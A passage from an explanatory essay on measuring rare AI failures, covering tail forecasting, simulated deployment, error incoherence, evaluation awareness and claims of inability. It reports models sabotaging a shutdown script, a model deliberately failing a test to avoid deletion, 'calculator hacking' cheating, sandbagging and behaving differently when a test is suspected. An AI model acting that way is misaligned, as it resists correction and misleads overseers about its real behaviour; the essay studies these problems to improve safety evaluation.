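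The results of *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) are compatible with this, although they seem at first to contradict it. The study asked 29 models 20 short questions, nearly all factual, in three framings each, such as neutrally, with a promised tip and with a threat. It collected 20 answers per framing. Each of the 16 frontier models took a single position across all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions. In less stable models, most of the variation was among answers to the same framing. But 20 answers per framing are too few to reveal a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000, so a model can look perfectly stable in this test and still have rare behaviours whose probability depends on the wording.

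### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer can't run a billion test requests before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate the tail from a few hundred or a few thousand. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. This keeps the two main sources of variation apart, because randomness between runs determines the result for one query, while differences between queries determine how the probabilities are spread. They then convert each probability p into a score:

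score = −ln(−ln p)

For many behaviours, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6. The line then implies that the exponent shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase:

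| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−2.5, or 0.3% |

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. With 900 queries, they predicted the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

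The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same population. Angell and colleagues' later results have a similar limit. They accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of their rewrites from the other 30%, but they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Their results are therefore good evidence that the predictions hold for new wordings of familiar requests, but weaker evidence that they hold for new requests.

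*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the input by using temperature zero, so that in principle only the prompt varies. It studies extremely long or repetitive responses, and estimates how rare they are by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts lead to long responses, 10% of those lead to very long ones, and 10% of those to extreme ones, the probability of an extreme response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough for an estimate. However, Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts artificially, and they caution that the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

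OpenAI addresses the problem of unrealistic prompts more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next response. They then compared its rates of misbehaviour with those after release. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set chosen because earlier models had failed on them, predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance.

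Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one, mainly because many rates hardly changed. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. This error arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production environment, including its tools, closely enough. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the simulation gave a different rate from real use.

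Even with a sample of this size, Williams and colleagues did not expect to detect a new behaviour that occurred less than about 0.003% of the time. A model that handled a million conversations a day could show such a behaviour up to about 30 times a day.

### Are failures systematic or incoherent?

An AI system that steadily pursues a wrong goal poses a different danger from one that makes scattered mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They divide a model's error on a task into bias, the distance between its typical answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter around the typical answer:

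error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose errors are all scatter scores 1.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. It was also higher in the longer half of attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They make an exception for flawed training objectives, which could cause consistent errors that come to dominate as models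 improve.

Graham and colleagues object to the measure itself. For multiple-choice answers it comes to approximately:

(1 − share of answers matching the most common one) / (1 − share of correct answers)

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with other formulas, but one of these, based on squared differences, would give the same two models 0.89 and 0.11. As a model improves, questions it always got wrong drop out of the total, so the score can rise even if its answers vary less. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for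 the smallest in each of three families, which seriously weakens the claim about model size.

The finding on reasoning length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one. The effect would then come from the questions rather than the models.

Another objection is that a ratio does not show the amount of error. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a tiny bias and a larger but still small variance, and asks why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. In the comments on the essay, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated parts of their blog post. They maintained that inconsistent bad behaviour would still be preferable to consistent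 bad behaviour, because it would not serve the same wrong goal in every run.

In the multiple-choice tests, each sample used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the input as well as sampling randomness. Agent W would have an error-incoherence of at least 98% if measured over many wordings of one task, even though its failures are entirely predictable once the wording is known. A high error-incoherence therefore does not prove that failures are random or that a second attempt will fix them.

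An ambiguous prompt can also make a model seem to have a hidden goal. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they had finished their work. A later study found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. A test with only the original wording would have supported a claim about self-preservation, even though most of the resistance depended on that wording.

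### When a model suspects a test

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test is like Agent W, except that its failures are triggered by real use instead of a particular wording. Suppose such a model suspects 80% of tests but never suspects real use, and takes a harmful action in 1% of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test. The measured rate will be 0.2%, while the rate in real use is 1%. More runs will only make the wrong figure more precise, and more wordings won't help if they all look equally artificial.

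Recent models often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the evidence by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests described in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading a model's output for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

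A high rate of recognizing tests means less if the model also mistakes real work for a test. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), the original model, when asked, called almost every episode an evaluation. Versions trained to respond to signs of oversight gave that answer less often overall, but more often when a message told them someone was watching.

Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which stating that they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another, in which researchers directly raised or lowered models' awareness of a test. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. So a test that a model recognises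 may understate the risk, overstate it or measure it correctly.

To find out whether signs of a test change an agent's behaviour, an evaluator has to vary those signs while keeping the task the same, and repeat each version enough times to rule out chance. Using real conversations avoids many of those signs. Williams and colleagues found that their models showed suspicion about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. This makes the misbehaviour rates from the simulations more believable, at least for ordinary chats. Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate realistically.

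### Claims that a system is unable to do something

A claim of inability is the strongest of the three, because it would hold even if the model or its user were trying to produce the harmful result. It is also the easiest to refute, since one genuine success is enough. Good behaviour is not evidence of inability. Refusing a dangerous request 10,000 times shows that a model tends to refuse, but not that it lacks the knowledge to comply.

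Repeated failures are evidence of inability only if the model was trying. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, though there was no evidence at that point that they did so spontaneously. IAPS describes a case closer to spontaneous underperformance, in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Deliberate failure can be consistent across runs and wordings, so it would look the same as a capability limit. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it in an exercise where auditors examine models that may be underperforming.

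### What developers report

Developers' safety reports increasingly cover realistic use, but a headline rate still gives little information about how results vary when a prompt is repeated or reworded. The Challenging Prompts results in OpenAI's system cards show how a model handles requests that caused problems before, but not how common problems are. They may also exaggerate progress, since some of the earlier failures probably happened by chance.

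In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* announced that simulated deployments had become part of the company's review before release. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing the predictions in system cards and later comparing them with what happened, which would let outsiders judge how far to trust the next predictions. The simulation generates one new response to each of many real conversations. This covers many wordings, so it suits claims that a failure is rare, but it doesn't show whether a failure would happen every time the same conversation was repeated or only once.

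Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage because companies can rarely share private conversations. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still useful predictions. A safety report should include the details that any reliability report should, plus the failure rate for the worst wording as well as the average, and the number of runs that ended with the agent refusing to take part or commenting on being tested.

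### Do fixed outputs help?

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical systems because refusals flip less often. But testing only fixed outputs can miss harmful answers that a model gives when sampled. In Angell and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B looked safe on 98.4% of the harmful requests when it gave one fixed answer to each, but with repeated sampling it eventually gave a harmful answer to 74% of them.

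Which figure matters depends on the released system. If it gives one fixed answer to each request, the rare answers that sampling produces will not occur, so it is correct to leave them out. If it samples, a test at temperature zero measures a different system. A more stable system is not always safer. In Larsen's tests, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at a temperature of 1, where labels flipped most often, though Larsen suspects that some of those responses were too incoherent to be useful.

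Fixing the outputs can also turn an agent like R into one like W. If the agent then always fails on 2% of wordings and never on the rest, its average failure rate stays the same, but the test with 30 wordings now has a 55% chance of missing the failures. Evaluators can make up for this by using a different wording in each of the 3,000 runs, since repeating a wording no longer adds information. They should first check that the outputs are fixed. Even at temperature zero, Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on only 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 on 17.6%.

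Deterministic outputs are most useful after a failure, because a developer or auditor can replay the failure exactly. But a fix that works on that request may not work on paraphrases of it, so the developer still has to test those.
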